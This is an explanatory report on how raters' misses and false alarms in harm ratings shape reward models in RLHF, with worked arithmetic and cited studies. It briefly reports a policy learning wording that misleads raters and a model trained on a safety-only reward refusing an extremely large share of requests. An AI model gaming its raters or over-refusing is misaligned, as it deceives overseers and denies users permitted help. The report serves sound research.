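# Asymmetric rater errors in human feedback and their effect on reward models

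## How ratings of harm become a reward, and the two ways a rater can err

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mostly for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer could hurt someone. People rate a sample of the original model's responses. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions become the reward for training the original model further. ChatGPT made the method widely known, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now part of a longer sequence of training stages.

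A rater judging harm can err in two ways, by passing a harmful response or by flagging a benign one. If raters pass harmful responses more often than they flag benign ones, the reward used to train the AI system can have the same imbalance. How much damage this does, and how much of it a developer can undo, depends on the form of the ratings and what else the developer knows about the raters.

### From ratings to a trained policy

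Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the procedure into three steps. First, the developer samples responses from the model and collects ratings of them. Second, the developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, by minimising a loss that measures how far its scores are from the ratings. Third, the developer adjusts the AI system itself, called the policy, so that its responses get high scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

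The reward model does all the scoring in that last step, even for responses unlike any that a person has read. Casper and colleagues point out that it has learned what people approve of, which can differ from what is desirable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a concrete case. For safety, DeepSeek assembled responses to 106,000 prompts, each response with a label of "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. It then trained the policy with a technique called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses (16 in DeepSeek's setup), the reward model scores them all, and each response receives an "advantage":

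advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Suppose that 12 of the 16 responses score 1 and the other four score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the 12 gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the four gets −1.73. If only one response scores 0, its advantage is −3.87, so the update lowers its probability much more strongly. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

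So a response's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the others in its group. If the reward model scores a harmful response like the benign ones, training does not make that response less probable. If one of the benign responses scores 0, the harmful response becomes more probable because its score is above the group average.

### One response or two

Each of DeepSeek's safety labels applies to a single response. Raters can instead compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which Lambert describes as the common practice for preference data. Safety work uses comparisons too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model that learned from pairs in which expert annotators had judged safety violations. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that single ratings have a practical advantage in products, because users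 leave clicks and likes on one response as they go, whereas a comparison requires them to stop and read two.

The form of the rating changes what the reward model learns. With single ratings, the model can predict a probability s that the response is acceptable, and a common loss is the binary cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where y is 1 if the rater passed the response and 0 if the rater flagged it. This ties each score to a fixed scale. With comparisons, the usual loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

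This matters for ratings of harm because even the preferred response in a pair may be harmful. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, drew 160 pairs from a widely used dataset released by Anthropic and had three annotators judge each pair again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the options. In the half of the sample about harmlessness, the annotators judged a significant proportion of pairs "both are bad". The original raters could not record that judgment because they had to choose one response as better.

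"Passing a harmful response" therefore has a direct meaning only for single ratings, not for comparisons, so the definitions that follow cover only single ratings.

Raters can also be AI models, and the definitions apply equally to them. DeepSeek trained its separate reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons that another of its language models had judged. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

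### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and discrimination

Call a response harmful or benign according to its true status under the rating guidelines, whatever any rater made of it. Call it flagged or passed according to what the rater recorded. Two probabilities then describe the rater's errors:

- the miss rate, m, is the probability that a harmful response is passed;
- the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that a benign response is flagged.

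The miss rate is a share of the harmful responses only, and the false-alarm rate is a share of the benign ones. Neither definition depends on the prevalence, π, which is the share of all responses that are truly harmful.

A rater flags harmful responses at the rate 1 − m and benign ones at the rate f. The difference between these flag rates is the rater's discrimination:

J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − m − f

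In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this quantity for automatic checkers that reward a model's answers, and trace it to the statistician Youden's 1950 work. At J = 1, the ratings are perfect. At J = 0, the rater flags harmful and benign responses at the same rate, so a flag carries no information. Below zero, the rater flags benign responses at a higher rate than harmful ones, and a developer would do better to reverse the ratings.

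J measures how much the ratings reveal, and it has nothing to say about which error dominates. A rater with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02 has a J of 0.58, and so does one with the two rates exchanged. Accuracy has the same defect. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested AI models as content moderators on a benchmark with about as many harmful items as benign ones. Two of them, gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, came out almost level, with accuracies of 85.6% and 86.4%. The first missed 19% of the harmful items and raised false alarms on 10% of the benign ones. The second missed 9% and raised false alarms on 19%. As sources of training labels these two would teach rather different lessons, and the accuracy figures give no hint of it. (They are AI moderators, so the numbers are no guide to how people err.)

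The usual names for these errors can be confusing because "false positive" means different things in two relevant literatures. Researchers who build harm detectors treat "harmful" as the positive result. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen AI outputs, defines the false positive rate as the share of safe content that a screening model classifies as unsafe. Researchers who study rewards treat "deserves the reward" as the positive result. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use "false positive" to mean a bad response that earns the reward. When the reward is for being harmless, a false positive in the first usage is a false negative in the second.

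| | Harm detection ("positive" = harmful) | Reward verification ("positive" = earns the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Benign response flagged: a false alarm | Harmful response rewarded: a miss |
| False negative | Harmful response passed: a miss | Benign response refused the reward: a false alarm |

A reader who applies a result about "false positives" from one literature to the other will get the direction of the error backwards. "Miss" and "false alarm" each have the same meaning in both literatures, so this report uses them from here on instead of "false negative" and "false positive".

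### A batch of 1,000 responses

Take 1,000 responses of which 50 are harmful, a prevalence of 5%. Let the miss rate be 0.40 and the false-alarm rate 0.02. These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic; what studies have measured is a separate matter. The expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Benign | 19 (false alarms) | 931 | 950 |
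| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

There are 20 misses and 19 false alarms. Anyone who counted mistakes would call this rater even-handed, although the rater is twenty times as likely to go wrong on a harmful response as on a benign one. The counts come out level because benign responses are 19 times as common:

misses / false alarms = (m / f) × π / (1 − π) = 20 × (50 / 950) ≈ 1.05

Any claim that raters lean toward one kind of error has to be about error rates, because the counts also depend on how many responses are harmful. In a batch with 500 harmful responses, the same rates produce 200 misses and 10 false alarms. With only five harmful responses, they produce two misses and about 20 false alarms, so the rater looks overcautious despite behaving exactly as before.

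Other summary figures are just as reassuring. The rater is right on 961 of 1,000 responses, an accuracy of 96.1%, but a rater who passed every response without reading it would score 95%. The rater flags 49 responses, one fewer than the true number of harmful ones. A developer who knew the prevalence and compared it with the number of flags would see no problem, even though 19 of the flagged responses are benign and the rater passed 20 harmful ones.

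The example also simplifies by using a single m of 0.40, which treats every harmful response as equally easy to miss. Pan and colleagues let both error rates vary from response to response. This is surely more realistic, since an overt threat is harder to overlook than a subtly wrong dose in medical advice. When the rates vary, m is an average over the harmful responses in the batch, so it can differ between batches even if the raters have not changed.

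### Error or disagreement

All of this assumes that each response is in fact either harmful or harmless, so that a rater can be wrong about it. The assumption would be uncontroversial if raters were checking arithmetic, but it needs defending for harm, because two careful people can read the same response and disagree about whether it is harmful.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of rating exercise in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In a descriptive exercise, raters give their own opinions, and there is no specified truth that would make an answer wrong. In a prescriptive exercise, raters should apply the one view set out in the guidelines. A rating that departs from that view is either the rater's error or a sign that the guidelines are inadequate.

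They also had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, judge the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Annotators who gave their personal opinion agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines, but 72.5% in the group given only a short definition, no better than with personal opinion. It seems that a guideline has to be quite detailed before it makes sense to speak of one true label. Even then, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since raters can all overlook the same subtle harm.

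Ratings of AI responses contain both error and disagreement, which are hard to tell apart from the ratings alone. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each conversation had ratings from 123 people and a gold label, which is a judgment by safety experts that the researchers treat as correct. Some raters flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would help with this kind of error. Others flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not settle whether deflecting is good enough, so the raters' view was defensible. Oesterling and colleagues add a third source of disagreement, differences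 in values, which neither better instructions nor a clearer policy would remove. A majority vote does not distinguish among the three.

Plain error may well be the smaller part of disagreement between raters. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error caused fewer than a quarter of those. The datasets contain comparisons of general quality, so the proportion for ratings of harm could be quite different.

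Calling a rating a miss therefore assumes that the guidelines, as some authority reads them, settle whether each response in the batch is harmful. The rates m and f measure how often a rater departs from that reading, and they change when the reading changes. Suppose the developer of the batch above reviews the 20 missed responses and decides that 10 of them were acceptable all along. Although no rater has changed a rating, the number of harmful responses falls from 50 to 40, the misses fall from 20 to 10, and the miss rate drops from 0.40 to 0.25.

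Gold labels can be revised in the same way. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a model that screens prompts and responses, reports that the benchmark's label was debatable in a notable portion of the model's apparent false alarms. In some domains, there may be no authority who can settle the correct label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. A rater's miss rate on such responses depends on which psychiatrist's judgments are treated as correct.

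## Do raters miss harm more often than they raise false alarms?

Raters probably miss harm more often than they raise false alarms when harm is rare or hard to spot, but this isn't always true. Research on related tasks, such as searching medical scans and reviewing code, gives good reason to expect people to miss more than they wrongly flag. It is hard to find studies that compare people's harm ratings of AI outputs with a trusted label and report the two error rates separately. Researchers have measured both rates for AI models that act as raters, and some of those models have a much higher rate of false alarms than of misses.

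### Rarity and the threshold for flagging

Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgments of this kind with signal detection theory. Suppose each response leaves the rater with an impression of how harmful it is, expressed as a number x. Harmful responses tend to produce higher numbers than benign ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The rater flags a response when x is above some threshold k. In the standard version of the theory, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign responses and on d′ for harmful ones. The error rates are then

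m = Φ(k − d′)  and  f = Φ(−k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The distance d′, called sensitivity, measures how well the rater can tell harmful responses from benign ones. The threshold k is separate from sensitivity and determines how strong an impression the rater needs before flagging a response. If k lies halfway between the two centres, at d′/2, the two error rates are equal. Psychologists call the distance of k from that midpoint the criterion, c = k − d′/2. In this model, raters miss harm more often than they raise false alarms exactly when c is positive.

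The rater in the earlier batch of 1,000 responses, with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, has a d′ of 2.31 and a criterion of 0.90. If this rater kept the same eye for harm but moved the threshold to the midpoint, both error rates would be about 12%. So a high miss rate need not mean that a rater cannot recognise harm. (The discrimination J would rise from 0.58 to 0.75, because J depends on the threshold and d′ does not.)

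People's threshold for reporting a target shifts when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in many kinds of search.

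Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1% to 30% of trials to one with targets on about half. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% CI 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not differ reliably. The criterion shift did not differ reliably between novices and professional radiologists or airport screeners. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

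A rater who raises the threshold as harm gets rarer isn't necessarily careless. To be right as often as possible, a rater in this model should set the criterion at

c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)/π]

which is zero when half of the responses are harmful and grows as harm becomes rarer. With a prevalence of 5% and a d′ of 2.31, the best criterion is 1.28. This rater misses 55% of the harmful responses, flags 0.8% of the benign ones and is right 96.5% of the time. The rater with m = 0.40 was right only 96.1% of the time, so a developer who rewarded accuracy would be rewarding the extra misses.

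The best criterion changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. The odds inside the logarithm are then multiplied by the weight of a false alarm divided by the weight of a miss. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the best criterion at 5% prevalence is zero again.

People seem to respond to such pressures. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block of trials, one group read that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%, though both figures were made up. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. A manager who complained only about missed harm could presumably have the same effect on safety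 raters.

### When rarity widens the category instead

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people may come to expect none.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues, whose work the meta-analysis reviews, asked people to sort items that varied along a continuous scale, and then made one of the categories rarer. People began to include items in that category that they would earlier have left out, which Levari and colleagues called prevalence-induced concept change. In harm rating, someone who has seen no threats for an hour would start to flag mere rudeness, so misses would fall and false alarms would rise. When Lyu and colleagues gave people feedback in tasks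 of this kind, people instead became more reluctant to use the rare category.

The widening shows up mainly when people classify items one at a time. Withholding feedback has had less effect in search tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which people without feedback showed no clear reluctance to report a rare target but did not reliably widen the category either.

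Safety raters are probably closer to the groups without feedback, since a developer who already knew the right label would have little need for the rating. The effect of rarity may then depend on the kind of harm. Finding one dangerous step in a long set of instructions is a search, so it seems reasonable to expect more misses than false alarms. There is much less reason to expect this when raters decide whether a joke is demeaning, which is closer to placing an item on a scale. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used images and road scenes, not AI outputs.

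### Too little time, too little knowledge

A rater needs to find only one harmful sentence to justify flagging a response, but has to check the whole response to justify passing it. A rater who stops early has usually found nothing, and so passes it. Time pressure should therefore cause misses much more often than false alarms.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes how video moderators at Google missed brief violations. The moderators had limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed policies to remember, and they often had to choose which parts to watch. Deodhar and colleagues therefore treated the absence of marked violations as only weak evidence that a video had none, because a violation might be in a part nobody had watched.

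They then gave moderators hints about where a model suspected a violation, and compared the moderators' decisions with those of more experienced reviewers who had no productivity targets. On videos with hints, moderators caught a 14% larger share of violations when the hints marked suspect segments directly than when an earlier version only plotted the model's scores. The share of their flags that were correct was also 7% higher. These are relative changes, so we can't tell how often the moderators missed violations without the original rates. But the moderators caught more violations without a larger share of their flags being wrong, so a high threshold for flagging doesn't fully explain the misses.

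Misses also depend on where people look. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known targets to a search task in which real targets were rare. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Eye tracking suggested that the added trials had drawn attention to items resembling the known targets, and the benefit depended on that resemblance. If raters behave similarly, they will be better at finding kinds of harm they have seen recently than new kinds.

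Lack of time can't explain all the errors that raters miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had paid contractors insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, then had contractors from the same pool review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per task. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did, even though the contractors who inserted the bugs had picked ones that an AI critic missed at least some of the time.

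The human reviewers also reported far fewer imaginary or trivial problems than the AI critics. Part of the gap may therefore come from a different threshold for reporting problems, because critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, and the human reviewers listed fewer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to these shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

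In a second experiment, which went beyond code, McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted critiques that reported nonexistent problems. Even so, the gap suggests that two unaided raters often overlook the same fault.

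Bugs and weak answers are not the same as harm, and the models in this experiment are long out of date. Raters probably still have difficulty spotting such flaws, since later models write longer and more complicated code.

### Confident wording

Some faults escape notice because the text around them is well written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models of the time, such as Llama 2. They told the models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain tone, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. For each type of error, the researchers also labelled 300 of the answers themselves.

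Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and this gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones than for ordinary answers. Cautious wording made crowdworkers too suspicious relative to ordinary wording, as they reported more factual errors in cautious answers even though the researchers found fewer.

Hosking and colleagues compared overall rates of reported errors, so comparing m and f takes one more step. If we treat answers with a factual error as harmful, the share of answers that raters flag minus the true share with an error equals (1 − π)f − πm. If raters undercount errors, this difference is negative and m/f is greater than (1 − π)/π. So if fewer than half of the answers contained an error, the undercount implies that m was greater than f. The researchers used their own labels as the truth, and they acknowledge that these were not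 strictly unbiased.

The experiment did not cover harmfulness, because harmful answers were too rare in the data. The result applies most naturally to harmful false information, such as a dangerous drug dose stated confidently. It applies less well to insults, which are no harder to notice when the author sounds sure of them. Training can make the problem worse if the policy learns to produce wording that misleads raters.

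### Human safety raters checked against other labels

The closest test of professional safety raters, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), used internet users' comments that Google's trained raters had already judged under its policies. To check the labels, researchers reviewed 500 of the comments, 100 flagged for each of four kinds of violation and 100 that the raters had passed. They judged that 8% of the passed comments violated a policy and that 0% to 2% of the flagged comments, depending on the policy, had been wrongly flagged.

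These figures are shares of the raters' verdicts, whereas m and f are shares of the truly harmful and benign comments. Converting between them requires knowing what share of comments the raters passed. In one live queue at Google, raters passed roughly 90%. Suppose the same error shares held there, with 8% of passes and 1% of flags mistaken. Out of 1,000 comments, raters would pass 900, including 72 harmful ones, and flag 100, including one benign one. The miss rate would be 72/171, or 42%, and the false-alarm rate would be 1/829, or 0.1%. If raters had passed only half of the comments, the same error shares would give a miss rate of about 7% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

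The direction of the asymmetry is the same either way, but its size is very uncertain because it depends on eight comments out of 100, and the researchers who rejudged them were not trained policy raters. Thomas and colleagues note that many of the comments that raters passed were offensive without clearly breaking a rule, and they went on to treat the original ratings as correct. If half of those eight comments were acceptable, the miss rate in the first calculation would fall from 42% to 27%.

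Another result from the same paper suggests that false alarms were more common than the check implies. When a model highlighted suspicious words for raters in a live queue, the share of violations they caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their flags that were correct rose by 11 points. So without the highlights, they must have missed at least 9% of violations, and at least 11% of their flags must have been wrong. That 11% is well above the 0% to 2% in the check. But if flags were as rare as in the queue above, raters would still flag only about 5% of benign comments even if half of all flags were wrong.

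For AI outputs, the available figures mostly measure agreement, which, like accuracy, doesn't show whether raters missed harm or raised false alarms. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators who had the relevant rule in front of them matched the benchmark's label on 72.6% of responses. These responses were borderline by design. The labels came from an AI model, so an annotator who disagreed with one may have been right.

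*BeaverTails* (2023), a large dataset of question-and-answer pairs, reports that crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe. Yeh and colleagues found that for 39% of the harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, fewer than half of eight reward models matched the human choice. Neither figure separates misses from false alarms. Some of the documented mistakes are false alarms, such as the flags that Oesterling and colleagues traced to the user's words instead of the chatbot's. The Oesterling dataset also has expert labels, so anyone with the data could calculate both error rates.

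### AI raters lean in both directions

Measurements of AI raters are easier to come by, and they rule out any general tendency toward misses. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on tweets that already had human labels:

| Model | Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Offensive language | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | Hate speech | 31.6% | 23.9% |
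| Mistral-7B | Offensive language | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Hate speech | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Offensive language | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hate speech | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient, and Mistral and Qwen as overcorrecting, but the table shows that their errors also depended on the task. Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the benign tweets as hate speech, but on offensive language both missed more often than they raised false alarms. On hate speech, Zephyr missed almost a third of the hateful tweets but still flagged 43.0% of all tweets, exactly the true share, because its false alarms offset its misses, much as in the batch of 1,000. Changing the instructions did not consistently correct these tendencies. Asking Zephyr to reason before answering cut its miss rate on hate speech to 20.2%, but it slightly raised the miss rates of the other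 two models.

Larger models can also err badly. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators label 1,250 AI responses for four kinds of harm, a total of 5,000 decisions. The annotators found harm in 146 of them. GPT-5, working from a public set of definitions, missed 76 of the harmful cases (52%) and wrongly flagged 233 of the benign ones (about 5%). Its false alarms outnumbered its misses because there were far more benign cases than harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 68% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign ones.

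The same version of GPT-5 did much better on users' prompts, with a miss rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The prompts were much shorter than the responses, with a median length of 21 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 221. Nearly half of GPT-5's errors on responses involved educational or explanatory framing, which suggests that graders, like people, have trouble judging text that mixes dangerous detail with legitimate explanation. Of the 141 responses with any harm, 95 were at the lowest level of severity, so the 52% miss rate is weak evidence of how often the grader would miss extreme harm.

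*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, reports the opposite imbalance. Its AI judge and human annotators labelled the same 500 responses. Measured against the human labels, the judge made 43 false alarms and 3 misses, a false-alarm rate of 13.7% and a miss rate of 1.6%. The paper attributes this imbalance to the judge reacting to the topic of a response and overlooking its content.

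If people tend to miss harm, treating their labels as the truth will count some of the AI raters' correct detections as false alarms. When Thomas and colleagues reviewed a sample of disagreements between a model and Google's raters over hate speech, they sided with the model 49% of the time and with the raters 43%. For violent extremism, they sided with the raters more often, 50% to 34%. So human labels may well exaggerate AI raters' false-alarm rates, though people would have to miss a great deal of harm to explain a rate of 60%.

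Developers also partly choose an AI rater's threshold, because many models produce a score and the developer decides how high it must be to count as a flag. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 could catch most hate speech on Twitter only if most of its flags were wrong. Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low, if hateful tweets are rare. For example, if 5 tweets in 1,000 are hateful, a model that wrongly flags 2% of the others produces about 20 false alarms and at most five correct flags.

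### What tips the balance

When harm is rare, the miss rate m is likely to be higher than the false-alarm rate f. At a prevalence of 5%, as in the batch of 1,000, f exceeds m only if false alarms outnumber misses by more than 19 to one. In the GPT-5 example, the ratio was about three to one, and f would have exceeded m only if the ratio had been above 33 to one. So even if a developer samples ordinary traffic and finds several false alarms for every miss, the rater's miss rate is still likely to be higher than their false-alarm rate.

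The premise is much weaker for datasets that developers have filled with harmful material. In BeaverTails, over 55% of the question-and-answer pairs are labeled "unsafe". If that is close to the true share, the false-alarm rate f exceeds the miss rate m when raters make about as many false alarms as misses. Harm is also too common in such datasets for its rarity to make raters reluctant to flag it. In other datasets, raters can still make more false alarms than misses if managers punish only misses, if the harm is a matter of degree and raters get no feedback, or if raters react to alarming words without reading how the response uses them.

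A developer can reasonably start by assuming that raters miss subtle harm in ordinary traffic more often than they flag harmless content. This assumption needs checking against gold labels for each kind of harm separately, because the more common type of error for Mistral and Qwen changed between offensive language and hate speech.

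## Ratings of single responses: how unequal errors distort the reward

A reward model trained on raters' flags learns the probability that a rater will flag each response, but developers usually want the probability that the response is harmful. If raters' errors depend only on whether a response is harmful or benign, a simple formula relates the two probabilities. The errors then don't change how the model ranks responses, but they shift the threshold at which it classifies a response as harmful and limit how strongly the reward can penalise harm. If errors also depend on what the response looks like, the ranking can be wrong too.

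### Errors that depend only on the true status

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) defines label noise as class-conditional when the probability of error is the same for every member of a class. For rating errors, the classes here are harmful and benign responses. Raters pass each harmful response with probability m and flag each benign one with probability f, whatever else the response contains.

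Let x be all the information the reward model has about a prompt and response, and let p(x) be the probability that a response with that x is harmful. Even if every response is either harmful or benign under the guidelines, x doesn't always determine which. If 30 out of 100 responses with the same x are harmful, p(x) is 0.30 for all of them.

A rater who flags a response has either caught real harm or raised a false alarm. Adding the two probabilities gives

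P(flagged | x) = (1 − m) p(x) + f (1 − p(x)) = f + J p(x)

where J is the discrimination, 1 − m − f. Song, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels*, derive the same relation and assume, as most work on the subject does, that m and f sum to less than 1. In other words, J must be positive.

For the rater in the earlier batch of 1,000, with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the flag probability is 0.02 + 0.58 p(x), which is 2% for a response that is certainly benign and 60% for one that is certainly harmful. The reward model learns this flag probability because binary cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals it. More ratings from the same raters make the model's estimate of the flag probability more precise, but don't bring it closer to p(x).

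The table compares this rater with one who has the same J of 0.58 but whose two error rates are both 0.21. The reward is the log-odds of passing, ln[P(passed | x) / P(flagged | x)], which is positive when a rater is more likely to pass the response than to flag it.

| Probability of harm, p(x) | Flag probability (m = 0.40, f = 0.02) | Reward | Flag probability (m = f = 0.21) | Reward | Reward with perfect ratings |
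|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3.9 | 21% | 1.3 | no upper limit |
| 0.10 | 8% | 2.5 | 27% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.83 | 50% | 0.0 | 69% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 60% | −0.4 | 79% | −1.3 | no lower limit |

### The order of responses survives

As long as J is positive, a response with a higher p(x) also has a higher flag probability. So if the reward model has learned the flag probabilities accurately, a developer who uses it only to pick the safest of several responses will make the same choice as with perfect ratings.

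Rater errors leave even the training signal unchanged if a developer uses the probability of passing as the only reward and trains the policy with the group-relative method from *DeepSeek-R1*. The probability of passing equals m + J(1 − p(x)), where 1 − p(x) is the true probability that the response is benign. The training method subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes m, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes J. Every advantage is therefore the same as it would be with perfect ratings.

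Real reward models are less exact. When J is small, the differences in reward between responses shrink, and the model's own errors can more easily outweigh them. The result also assumes that the reward is the probability itself. Using log-odds instead keeps the order of the responses but changes their advantages, because log-odds stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

### The cut-off moves

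Many uses of a reward model need a verdict as well as an order. A developer might filter training data, or give a reward of 1 to any response that the model would pass. The natural cut-off is a flag probability of 50%. Setting f + J p(x) equal to 0.5 shows what this means in terms of actual harm:

p(x) = (0.5 − f) / J = 0.5 + (m − f) / (2J)

With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the model flags a response only if it is more than 83% likely to be harmful. If 80 of 100 responses that the model can't distinguish are harmful, it passes all 100.

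The size of the shift depends on m − f, so equal error rates cause no shift. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this for error rates below one half, where equal rates move every flag probability toward 50% but never across it. The 50% cut-off is therefore still correct for the rater whose error rates are both 0.21.

When m is above one half, a reward model with a 50% cut-off never flags anything, because even a certainly harmful response has a flag probability of only 1 − m. If m is 0.55 and f is 0.02, the clearest harm gets a flag probability of 45% and a reward of +0.2. GPT-5 and Zephyr-7B had miss rates above one half in some of the tests described earlier. In this example, J is still 0.43 and the model still ranks responses correctly, but a developer who used the 50% cut-off might conclude that it had learned nothing.

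A developer who knows m and f can solve the problem by moving the cut-off to f + J/2, which is 31% for the rater with m = 0.40. The developer can also use the rates to correct the training loss, as Pan and colleagues do in CleanRM. However, the rates are hard to determine.

### Scores bunch together at the harmful end

With perfect ratings, the log-odds have no limits, so the reward keeps falling as the model's estimated probability of harm rises. It falls by 2.4 points between 90% and 99%. With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the same step lowers the reward by only 0.2. No response can score below about −0.4, because raters pass 40% of even the most clearly harmful responses.

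Raising the chance of harm from zero to 10% lowers the reward by 1.4 points, more than the 1.2 points it loses when the chance rises from 50% to 100%. The reward therefore separates clearly harmless responses from slightly doubtful ones quite sharply, but hardly separates probable harm from certain harm.

The gap between the scores of clearly benign and clearly harmful responses is still larger for this rater (4.3 points) than for the rater with equal errors (2.6 points), because a very low false-alarm rate gives benign responses a high score. A high miss rate can therefore make the penalty for harm smaller or larger than equal errors with the same J would, depending on how the developer uses the score.

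### Adding a score for helpfulness

A safety score alone is a poor reward because a policy can score well by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a safety classifier's verdict as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe but refused an extremely large share of requests. A second version, whose reward also included response quality and a penalty for excessive refusal, avoided this problem. Its safety rate, measured by a different classifier, still rose from about 60% to over 97%.

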